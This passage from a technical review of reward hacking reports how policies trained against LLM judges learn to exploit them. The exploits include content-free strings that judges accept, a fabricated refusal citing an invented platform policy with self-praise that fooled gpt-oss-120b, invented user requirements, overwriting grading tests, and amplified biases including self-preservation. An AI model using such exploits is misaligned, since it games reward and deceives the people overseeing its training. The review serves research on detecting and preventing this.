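| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% | 76.9% → 41.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% | 80.6% → 69.4% |

The change helped three of the judges overall but more than tripled the error rate of Qwen2.5-7B. Those three still accepted at least 40% of the strings on average.

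Voting can't correct an error that a judge makes consistently. Suppose it accepts a particular string on a particular question with probability $p$ each time. If the five verdicts are independent, the majority accepts it with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If a judge accepts an answer in 30% of single verdicts, voting reduces the acceptance rate to 16%, but if it accepts the answer in 90%, voting raises the rate to 99%. The researchers sampled at a low temperature, which makes repeated verdicts more alike, so voting may have had little effect here. They changed reasoning and voting together, so the table doesn't separate their effects.

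### Whether the judge solves the problem itself

The results with reasoning fit the hypothesis that judges solve the problems themselves. All four judges accepted the strings most often on the grade-school problems and least often on the olympiad problems. A judge that matches its own answer to the reference can make this mistake only on problems it can solve. The rise for Qwen2.5-7B is especially suggestive because it was largest on the easiest problems and almost absent on the hardest.

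The pattern is less consistent when the judges give immediate verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B was again fooled most often on the grade-school problems, but the two Llama judges were fooled slightly less often on those than on the olympiad problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 5% of the strings on GSM8K and 28% on AIME. If its errors came mainly from solving the problem, it would probably have accepted a larger share on GSM8K than on AIME.

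Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test on two judges. They removed the question, leaving only the response and the reference answer, so the judges couldn't solve the problem themselves.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B, with question → without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question → without |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 0.0% | 12.8% → 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 2.8% | 22.1% → 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.0% |
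| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% → 4.9% | 9.0% → 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 50.1% | 15.2% → 2.3% |

The hypothesis predicts the drop on the mathematics benchmarks. But removing the question also simplifies the judge's task, and a missing answer may be easier to notice when only a reference appears beside it. On NaturalReasoning, the larger judge still accepted half of the strings without seeing the questions, so something else must have led it to accept them. The researchers describe their explanation as preliminary, and after these tests it remains plausible for some mathematics problems but incomplete.

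Solving the problem first had the opposite effect in Zhou's experiments, where a judge that had to write down its own answer rejected almost all wrong answers from the policy. That judge had no reference answer, so it could compare its solution only with the policy's. A judge that has a reference can compare its own correct answer with the reference and overlook the response it is supposed to grade.

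Huang and colleagues instead suggest that judges are easier to mislead when they write out their reasoning, because the response can influence that reasoning and therefore the verdict. They also suggest that training a judge only to classify answers as correct or incorrect teaches it to ignore irrelevant text. The xVerify judges, which output only a verdict, accepted fewer than 1% of the strings on average.

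xVerify differs from the other judges in both its output and its training, so this comparison can't show which of the two explanations is right. Written reasoning can't be the only cause, since Qwen2.5-72B and both Llama judges accepted most of the ten short strings when giving only a verdict.

### Universal phrases and null models

Researchers had already found similar weaknesses in judges that score or compare answers. As Zhao and colleagues recount, *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) showed that adding a short phrase to a poor answer could make a judge much more likely to prefer it. The same phrases worked across different questions.

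Another 2024 paper, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* by Zheng, Pang and colleagues, went further by testing "null models", which give the same meaningless output to every question. These models achieved high win rates on several benchmarks that use LLM judges, so a high rank on those benchmarks did not guarantee that a system could answer any question.

In both cases the researchers designed the text to fool the judge, whereas the policies in the later training runs learned to give content-free responses through ordinary reinforcement learning. Automated token searches, which Gupta and Joshi also survey, can find more strings that fool judges.

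### What newer judges accept

Lyu and colleagues audited a set of judges, including two Qwen models released in 2026, using the 471 problems from the earlier study and 14 fixed strings. Thirteen of the strings represent the kinds Huang and colleagues had defined, and the last is "Thought process:". The table shows the results for the two strings that most resemble what policies wrote in the failed training runs.

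| Judge | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier (1.5B) | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 86% |
| xVerify (0.5B) | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |

Testing strings individually can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in an average. In the earlier study, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 8% of responses made up of symbols, averaged over several symbols. Lyu and colleagues report that the acceptance rate for a single string can differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points. On real responses from the policy, half of them correct, the same judge was right 98.7% of the time.

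Qwen2.5-7B didn't see the questions in this audit, so it can't have been solving the problems. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, this model accepted each of their strings at most 22% of the time, compared with 86% for "Thought process:" here. The prompts and problems differed, so removing the question may not protect a judge in every setting. Without the question, a judge could still make the error by filling a gap with the reference answer, as R1-Distill-Verifier seems to have done with the 0.3.

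R1-Distill-Verifier is much more vulnerable than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model it was fine-tuned from. Huang and colleagues attribute a similar difference in their own tests to fine-tuning, but part of the difference between these two models may come from their prompts. Only the fine-tuned judge's prompt includes the question, and Zhao's tests suggest that including the question can by itself raise the false-positive rate. None of these studies compares the two models with the same prompt.

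The two 2026 models rejected nearly everything, except that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems, more than any other judge in the table. Its next-highest rates were 3.2% for "Thought process:" and 0.6% for a fake system notice. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and "True" on 0.4%, and always rejected the other strings.

This is a clear improvement on Qwen2.5-7B, but the audit covers only 14 strings, all published in earlier papers, so newer models may have learned to reject those particular strings. The audit also includes no current proprietary models, so the rates for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet may not apply to their successors.

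The remaining weakness in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could matter in training, because a policy needs only one string that works. Lyu and colleagues then trained policies against that judge but not against Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted the strings too rarely to give a policy much to learn from.

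## Which exploit a policy finds first during training

A policy may never exploit a serious flaw in its judge, because reinforcement learning makes a kind of answer more common only if the policy already writes it occasionally and the judge rewards it.

Egashira and colleagues observed both conditions with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". A Qwen base model trained with this verifier solved 0.6% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct one. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word, so it learned about as well as it would have with a correct verifier. When the flawed verifier accepted wrong "python" answers only half the time, the base models did not exploit it either.

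### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in one number. Propensity, $p$, is how often the policy produces a pattern before it trains against the judge. The pattern's exposure is its propensity times the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) for it. Multiplying exposure by $N$, the number of answers the policy writes in a training step, gives the expected number of rewarded answers:

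$$\text{rewarded answers per step} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

A common pattern can earn more total reward than a rarer one that fools the judge more reliably. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 61% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The common pattern's lead tends to grow, because each reward makes it a little more common in later steps.

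Exposures from here on are in rewarded answers per step of 256.

### Planting 14 patterns at known rates

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a policy that almost never writes empty or fake answers by itself. Of its 174,760 answers to mathematics problems, only 19 matched any of the 14 patterns in their audit of judges. They therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with strings such as "{" and "Thought process:".

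The researchers made three versions of the policy. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third, with the percentages rotated across patterns. This varies the policy's propensity to write a pattern such as "{" without changing a judge's false-positive rate on it.

The researchers measured propensity by sampling 4,000 answers from each version of the policy on each set of problems, and recorded the exposures before training. Each run then lasted 300 GRPO steps, with the judge as the only source of reward. In 24 runs, they paired four judges with the three versions of the policy on both hard and easy problems. Nine more runs used three other judges on the hard problems to check whether the results carried over. The last three of the 36 main runs used a policy with no planted patterns.

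A policy exploited a pattern in 12 of these runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Those 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are not independent tests. A static audit is better at predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the original judges, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and the false-positive rate alone did so 93.7% of the time. The audit rules out many candidates because most patterns that a judge rejects never become common, but it is much less reliable at predicting which of the remaining patterns a policy will exploit first.

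Exposure also explains the earlier finding that training exploited R1-Distill-Verifier but not DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the less accurate model it was built on. Lyu and colleagues ran both judges against the same policies. On hard problems, the policies exploited R1-Distill-Verifier, which is easier to fool, in all three runs. They exploited the DeepSeek model in one run, the only one in which any pattern's exposure reached 1.92.

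That number was the lowest exposure at which a policy exploited any pattern in the 24 runs. Using it as a cutoff correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with new judges. The exception was a run with General-Verifier, in which the top pattern had an exposure of 2.74 but the policy never exploited it.

#### When exploitation begins

If a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to become established, doubling its exposure should halve the wait. The data fit this well. For the first pattern exploited in each run, the researchers fitted the starting step $t$ to exposure $x$ and got

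$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

which puts the start at about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and step 70 for an exposure of 4. By then, the winning patterns had each collected several hundred rewards. The exact number varied from run to run, so the formula gives only a rough date.

### Runs predicted in advance

About a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs contained planted strings, far more than any developer would include by accident. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose each pair so that exposure favored one pattern and either propensity or the false-positive rate favored the other. Before training, they recorded the predicted winner and a range of likely starting steps.

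The table gives the range over the two runs for each pair.

| Judge | Planted pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Both runs |
| | Proof announced but not given | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | Neither |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Both runs |
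| | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | Neither |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Proof announced but not given | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Both runs |
| | Fake system notice | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | Neither |

The same judge accepted the announced proof 90% of the time in both contests, so the false-positive rate can't explain why the proof lost one and won the other.

Exploitation began between steps 40 and 60 in these runs, always earlier than the central estimate but within the predicted range. The ranges were wide, though, and for one run the central estimate was step 82 with a range of 44 to 153.

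Four other runs repeated earlier ones with one pattern masked, meaning that a rule rejected it whatever the judge decided. In two runs, masking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change the winner. In the other two, the researchers masked the original winner, and a different pattern took its place. Exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure had correctly predicted the replacement in one of these two runs but not in the other.

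| Measure used to pick the winner | Main runs (12) | Two planted patterns (6) | One pattern masked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Highest false-positive rate | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Highest propensity | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The single measures look worse in the last two columns than they would on a random set of runs, because Lyu and colleagues picked cases where the measures disagree. Those are also the cases that are useful for distinguishing the measures.

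### Why exploits spread on hard problems

In the main runs, the policy exploited patterns only on hard problems, which it got right 17% of the time before training. On easy problems, which it got right 76% of the time before training, some patterns did not spread despite exposures as high as 9.4. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems and none on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

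The explanation lies in GRPO's advantage formula. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of 8 answers, the mean reward is $q$ and the sample standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}$$

An accepted answer therefore gets the advantage

$$A = \frac{1-q}{s} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An accepted answer's group-normalized advantage is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 65%, which are close to the acceptance rates on hard and easy problems early in training. An accepted "{" therefore gets a much larger advantage when most other answers in its group have failed.

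A pattern also costs the policy something each time the judge rejects it, since a rejected answer gets $-q/s$. If the judge accepts the pattern with probability $f$, its average advantage is

$$f\,\frac{1-q}{s} - (1-f)\,\frac{q}{s} = \frac{f-q}{s}$$

So training favors a pattern only when the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's answers in general. At an acceptance rate of 61%, the pattern in the earlier example has an average advantage of 0.96 on the hard problems, where it would spread, and −0.08 on the easy ones, where it would slowly disappear even with the same exposure.

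Exposure leaves this comparison out. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied propensity by the average advantage instead, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose from 97.4% to 99.3%, mainly because the new score correctly ranked the easy-problem patterns lower. The new score also helps explain the failed prediction in the masked runs. Exposure had ranked the fake system notice first, but the judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers overall, so writing it brought almost no benefit. The new score still ranked the actual winner second.

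Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. A reward would then be worth about 0.8 on the hard problems and between 0.33 and 0.39 on the easy ones, so a gap would remain. The hard and easy problems came from two sources in different proportions and may differ in more than difficulty, which weakens the evidence from training. Among problems from a single source, the judges' acceptance rates differed by about as much, but the researchers did not train policies on such a set.

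### Later takeovers

A policy can later replace the first exploit it finds with another. In three of the four low-share runs where the pattern that did not take off first had the higher false-positive rate, that pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the other and had replaced it by step 300. Its starting exposure was between 0.9 and 1.5, lower than that of any pattern that took off first in the main runs.

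This follows from the average-advantage formula. Suppose nearly all the responses in a typical group come to contain a claim of correctness that passes 61% of the time. The group's acceptance rate $q$ then approaches 0.61, and the average advantage of another response with that claim is close to zero. A pattern that passes 90% of the time still has a positive average advantage, so it spreads if the policy ever writes it. If real attempts at a hard problem pass about 20% of the time, their average advantage is now negative, and training pushes the policy further away from solving the problem.

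Lyu and colleagues found a second exploit in six runs in total, and in each one the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one. But the better pattern can take over only if it stays in the policy's answers long enough. In the fourth low-share run of this kind, the announced proof had already disappeared from the answers, and the weaker claim of correctness stayed dominant to the end.

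### Exploits that can appear in good answers

None of the 14 patterns contains any real work, so an answer can't follow one and also solve the problem. Many other exploits are features of otherwise normal answers, such as a stock phrase or a style of layout. How early a policy finds one of these also depends on whether the feature tends to appear in good answers before training.

Egashira and colleagues tested this by training models against verifiers that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They used about 60 phrases, one per run. They first calculated each phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing it would get from a correct verifier. It is positive if the phrase tends to appear in better answers. These four examples show the main outcomes.

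| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that appeared mostly with correct answers spread, and true reward leveled off early because the verifier soon accepted nearly every output. "Reason step by" was common and appeared mostly with bad answers. It came to dominate the policy's outputs, and the policy began repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" also appeared mostly with bad answers but was rarer, and the policy stopped using it and learned the task normally.

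Exposure alone makes it hard to explain why the phrase did not spread in the "let me verify" run. The verifier always accepted the phrase, and these runs used 256 answers per step, so the run started with about 15 rewarded answers per step containing it, far above any threshold in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues. Some of those answers were correct and would have earned a reward anyway, but the phrase would still have been a strong candidate based on exposure. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the reward for correct answers pushed the policy away from the phrase before it could spread.

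#### Timing planted biases in rubric judges

Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL to study similar exploits in rubric grading. One judge scores each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, and another checks it for a single planted feature, which adds a bonus of 0.5. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can see when the bonus starts to drive training.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on following instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) and answering medical questions (HealthBench). Each run gave a bonus for one of four features: particular words such as "empower", a warm closing tone, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed three-part structure. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the bonus had noticeably inflated the reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

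The odds ratio in the table compares good answers with the rest during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Hacking begins at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm tone | Never | – |
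| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Three-part structure | Never | – |

Within each task, the policy was quicker to find features that tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary learning makes such features more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. A policy seldom ends a formatting exercise with good wishes or forces medical advice into a rigid structure, and they attribute the two runs without hacking to this rarity, which would be a case of low propensity.

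The relationship with the odds ratio is based on three runs per task and weakens across tasks. Wang and colleagues report that it holds for other bonus sizes, but their figures do not fit that claim well. With a bonus of 0.3, the word preference on HealthBench had an odds ratio of 0.79, and the policy exploited it from step 133. The structure preference on VerInstruct had a higher ratio, 0.88, but the policy did not exploit it until step 316. The same reversal appears with a bonus of 1.0.

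The size of the bonus had a clearer effect on timing. For the HealthBench words, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking start at step 70 instead of step 133. Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure counts rewards from a yes-or-no judge, so a version for graded scores would also have to include how many points a feature adds.

Once a policy has found an exploit, how quickly the exploit spreads through its answers depends partly on how hard the rewarded feature is to write. When told to include each feature, Qwen3-4B used the rewarded words every time but produced the three-part structure only 66% of the time. In training, the share of HealthBench answers with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in under 30 steps. The share of VerInstruct answers with the three-part structure took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

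### Exploits that nobody planted

The main results on exposure come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The researchers had planted the patterns, and no exploitation occurred in the three control runs without planting. In another run without planting, which used the vulnerable R1-Distill-Verifier, only 5 of the policy's 76,800 answers contained such patterns.

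At its natural propensity, that policy would start with an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every pattern. At that exposure, the timing formula puts the start of exploitation after more than 10,000 steps, though this extrapolates well beyond the data behind the formula. Yet the policies that Huang and colleagues trained without planting began exploiting their judge after 200 to 450 steps. Either those policies wrote such strings more often to begin with, or they came to exploit the judge in a way that the formula doesn't describe.

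Chance also matters more when a pattern is rare. In an experiment by Li, included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, ten training runs on mathematics differed only in their random seed. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that became entrenched within about 170 steps. An exposure estimate for that policy and judge could at best have given the odds of a collapse.

Something like planting can happen by accident, because developers often fine-tune a policy on another model's answers before reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which 1.2% of these answers contained hacking. Two of the six models fine-tuned on them began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Without that fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to hack, with milder damage. The models hacked by overwriting the tests that graded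 their answers. The experiment therefore involved no learned judge, but it shows how a policy can inherit a tendency to hack.

*SimHack* (2026) argues that the starting policy alone can't predict when hacking will take over, because the rest of the training set-up matters too. A policy that rarely hacks at first may still discover an exploit and amplify it quickly. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' results on exposure, because exposure also uses the judge's false-positive rate and they tested it with nearly all training settings held fixed. Their timing formula probably would not carry over to a different learning rate or group size.

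A policy may also develop an exploit in stages. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of their Gaia2 verifier as a reward, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its messages and other actions, until the LLM judge could no longer assess them and accepted wrong results. Sampling the agent before training would probably have revealed only the simplest code, if any, and the judge might have rejected it.

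## What changes as optimization gets stronger

Before 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimization but had rarely measured it, because each measurement takes many human labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a gold-standard reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold-standard model. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and tracked how the gold-standard model scored them.

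### Overoptimization curves

To put different amounts of optimization on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimized policy $\pi$ had moved from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

For best-of-n the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ depends only on the number of answers. The gain in the gold-standard score, $R$, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

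$$R_{\text{bon}} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how much the policy gains at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. The table below shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for illustration.

| Answers sampled | Distance $d$ | Gold-standard gain |
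|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing the answer the judge scores highest out of 16 gives 90% of the largest possible gain in true quality. Past about 150 answers, the chosen answer's true quality declines, slowly at first, and at 24 million it is no better than a random answer. The judge's score for the chosen answer keeps rising throughout.

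The curve for reinforcement learning bends down more gently, because $\ln d$ grows more slowly than $d$. But the two methods are hard to compare at equal distance, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain, and part of that movement may be unrelated to the reward. In these experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the run early and did not improve the trade-off between gain and distance.

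Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more firmly than they support one formula.

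These curves measure how much quality the policy loses but don't identify which exploits cause the loss. A policy that pads its answers and one that flatters the user could produce the same α and β. Gao and colleagues mention seeing very long answers in other experiments, but they did not sort the outputs by exploit. They also warn that the curves may no longer hold once policies can actively manipulate the judge, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

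### Searching through more answers

How far a search can usefully go depends on how much the judge has learned. In a theoretical model by Aouad and colleagues, the judge learns from $M$ comparisons, so it has information about at most $2M$ answers. Picking among any others is guesswork. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

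where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from the search and the second from the data. Since $K$ is about $\ln n - 1$ for best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons justify sampling at most about ten times as many answers.

The researchers tested the predicted growth by training judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and letting each choose among up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts. For the smallest judge, the best gain at each data size closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit). A straight line in $M$ reached only 0.571, but $\ln M$ reached 0.990, so the experiment is better evidence for slow growth than for the square root. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 1.4.

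Sampling more answers can also turn up exploits that a smaller sample would usually miss. Suppose a policy writes a certain exploit once in 10,000 answers and the judge always scores it highest. With the same policy and judge, the exploit will appear and win in 0.16% of sets of 16 answers, but in 56% of sets of 8,192.

Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and took all the answers from the starting model, so their results are little evidence about exploits that a policy learns over many updates.

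### Training for longer against a judge that reasons

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the 2022 experiment with newer models. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges scored immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then used GRPO to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

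Policies trained against judges that scored immediately hacked them severely. Most eventually earned the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. This happened with every judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though the fall came later with larger judges.

Runs against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters raised the gold-standard score too. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

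The researchers then read the outputs and found that the Llama-3.1-8B policy used the same trick in more than 100 examples. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed, it refused, claiming that the platform's policy forbade writing essays. It then added a marker that appeared to end the response, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. Finally, it made up a policy that banned this exact request.

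The trick also fooled the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b. Its prompt already contained rules against manipulation, because manipulation had appeared in earlier trial runs. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this trick, but the model still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, the policy scored 89.6% for creative writing, while OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 92.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%, against 86.8% for o3. But a second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Its outputs added invented requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real, which put the other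 answer at a disadvantage.

A judge's agreement with the gold standard before policy training predicted these outcomes poorly. The table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' gold-standard score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, immediate score with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
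| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but training against them led to opposite results. The judge whose policy fooled the gold standard had been trained to imitate the gold standard's reasoning. A plausible explanation is that it picked up the gold standard's weaknesses along with its accuracy. Exploits that worked only on the small judge would then have been harder to find, and the policy would have kept searching until it found one that worked on both. The study doesn't test this directly.

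If the run had stopped at step 600, the same policies would have shown only modest progress, and a developer might have concluded that reasoning judges are safe to train against.

### How reward can rise while accuracy falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when further training makes hacking worse in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers it accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so accuracy is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 60% to 70% while $q$ rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up by ten points but accuracy drops from 54% to 49%.

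Training sorts answers into correct ones (G), wrong ones that pass (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let $s$ be the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that group more likely, more precisely the gradient of its log-probability. The wrong share of accepted answers then grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so it helps exploits that are already common spread further. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct answers. When it is negative, learning the task works against the exploit, and the exploit fades if this term outweighs the second. That may be why the policy dropped the rewarded phrase "let me verify" in the experiments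 by Egashira and colleagues.

More steps therefore don't always mean more hacking. The condition applies at a single moment and can change as the policy changes. The theory also assumes a fixed verifier and a smooth version of training without sampling noise.

Moya and colleagues show that the complete record of a training run, including every answer, verdict and gradient, would be the same whether some accepted answers were wrong or all were correct. A monitor therefore cannot detect accepted errors without other information about correctness, and no adjustment based on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce those errors without also reducing correct answers.

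In practice, knowledge from outside the record can expose an exploit. For example, anyone who reads "Thought process:" knows that it isn't an answer. Liu and colleagues also needed an outside check, because a second automated score had only confirmed the first. Moya and colleagues call such checks audits. In their experiments, using correctness labels for some of the accepted answers reduced the errors and raised accuracy.

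### Biases that come along with good answers

Stronger optimization can even amplify a feature that lowers the judge's score. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and did not.

Developers often build preference data from the policy's own answers, so a habit like this can get into the labels. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so a preference for the word doesn't explain the imbalance. Human annotators produced a similar imbalance,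 36% against 1%.

As a result, a reward model trained on these labels scored the version with the word "AI" higher in 77% of pairs with similar content. PPO and DPO then raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to nearly 100%, and best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%.

Hahm and colleagues next replaced this reward model with four existing ones, all of which scored answers higher when they didn't mention AI and the content was similar. The share of winning answers that mentioned AI still rose as $n$ grew, because the reward models selected good answers and this policy's good answers happened to mention AI.

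A simple calculation shows how fast this can work. If a share $b$ of the answers is both good and biased, and the judge picks one of these whenever it can, the winner is biased with probability

$$1 - (1-b)^n$$

In a version of the experiment without the trigger phrase, $b$ was 45%. The formula gives 91% for four answers and almost 100% for 16. With a reward model trained on the policy's own answers, the measured values were 82% and 97%.

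Adding "AI" to an answer would tend to raise its score from the reward model trained on the skewed labels and lower its score from the four outside models, so only the first has an exploitable bias here. The user gets the biased answer in both cases, and the bias can be harmful. In further tests, best-of-n amplified all nine biases that the researchers planted, including promotion of Tesla, sexist claims and a wish for self-preservation.

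The skewed reward model also affected policies that had no such habit. PPO training raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 10% to 21% for a Qwen3-4B policy and from 11% to 15% for a Llama-3.2-3B policy, measured where answer quality peaked. These increases are much smaller than the rise to nearly 100% in the main experiment, which suggests that the policy's own habit caused most of that rise.

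The effect depends on a link between the bias and answer quality. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share of biased answers from 11% to 33% when they were only slightly better than unbiased ones, but did not raise it when they were no better. Hahm and colleagues created this link deliberately and leave open whether ordinary training produces one.

### More capable policies

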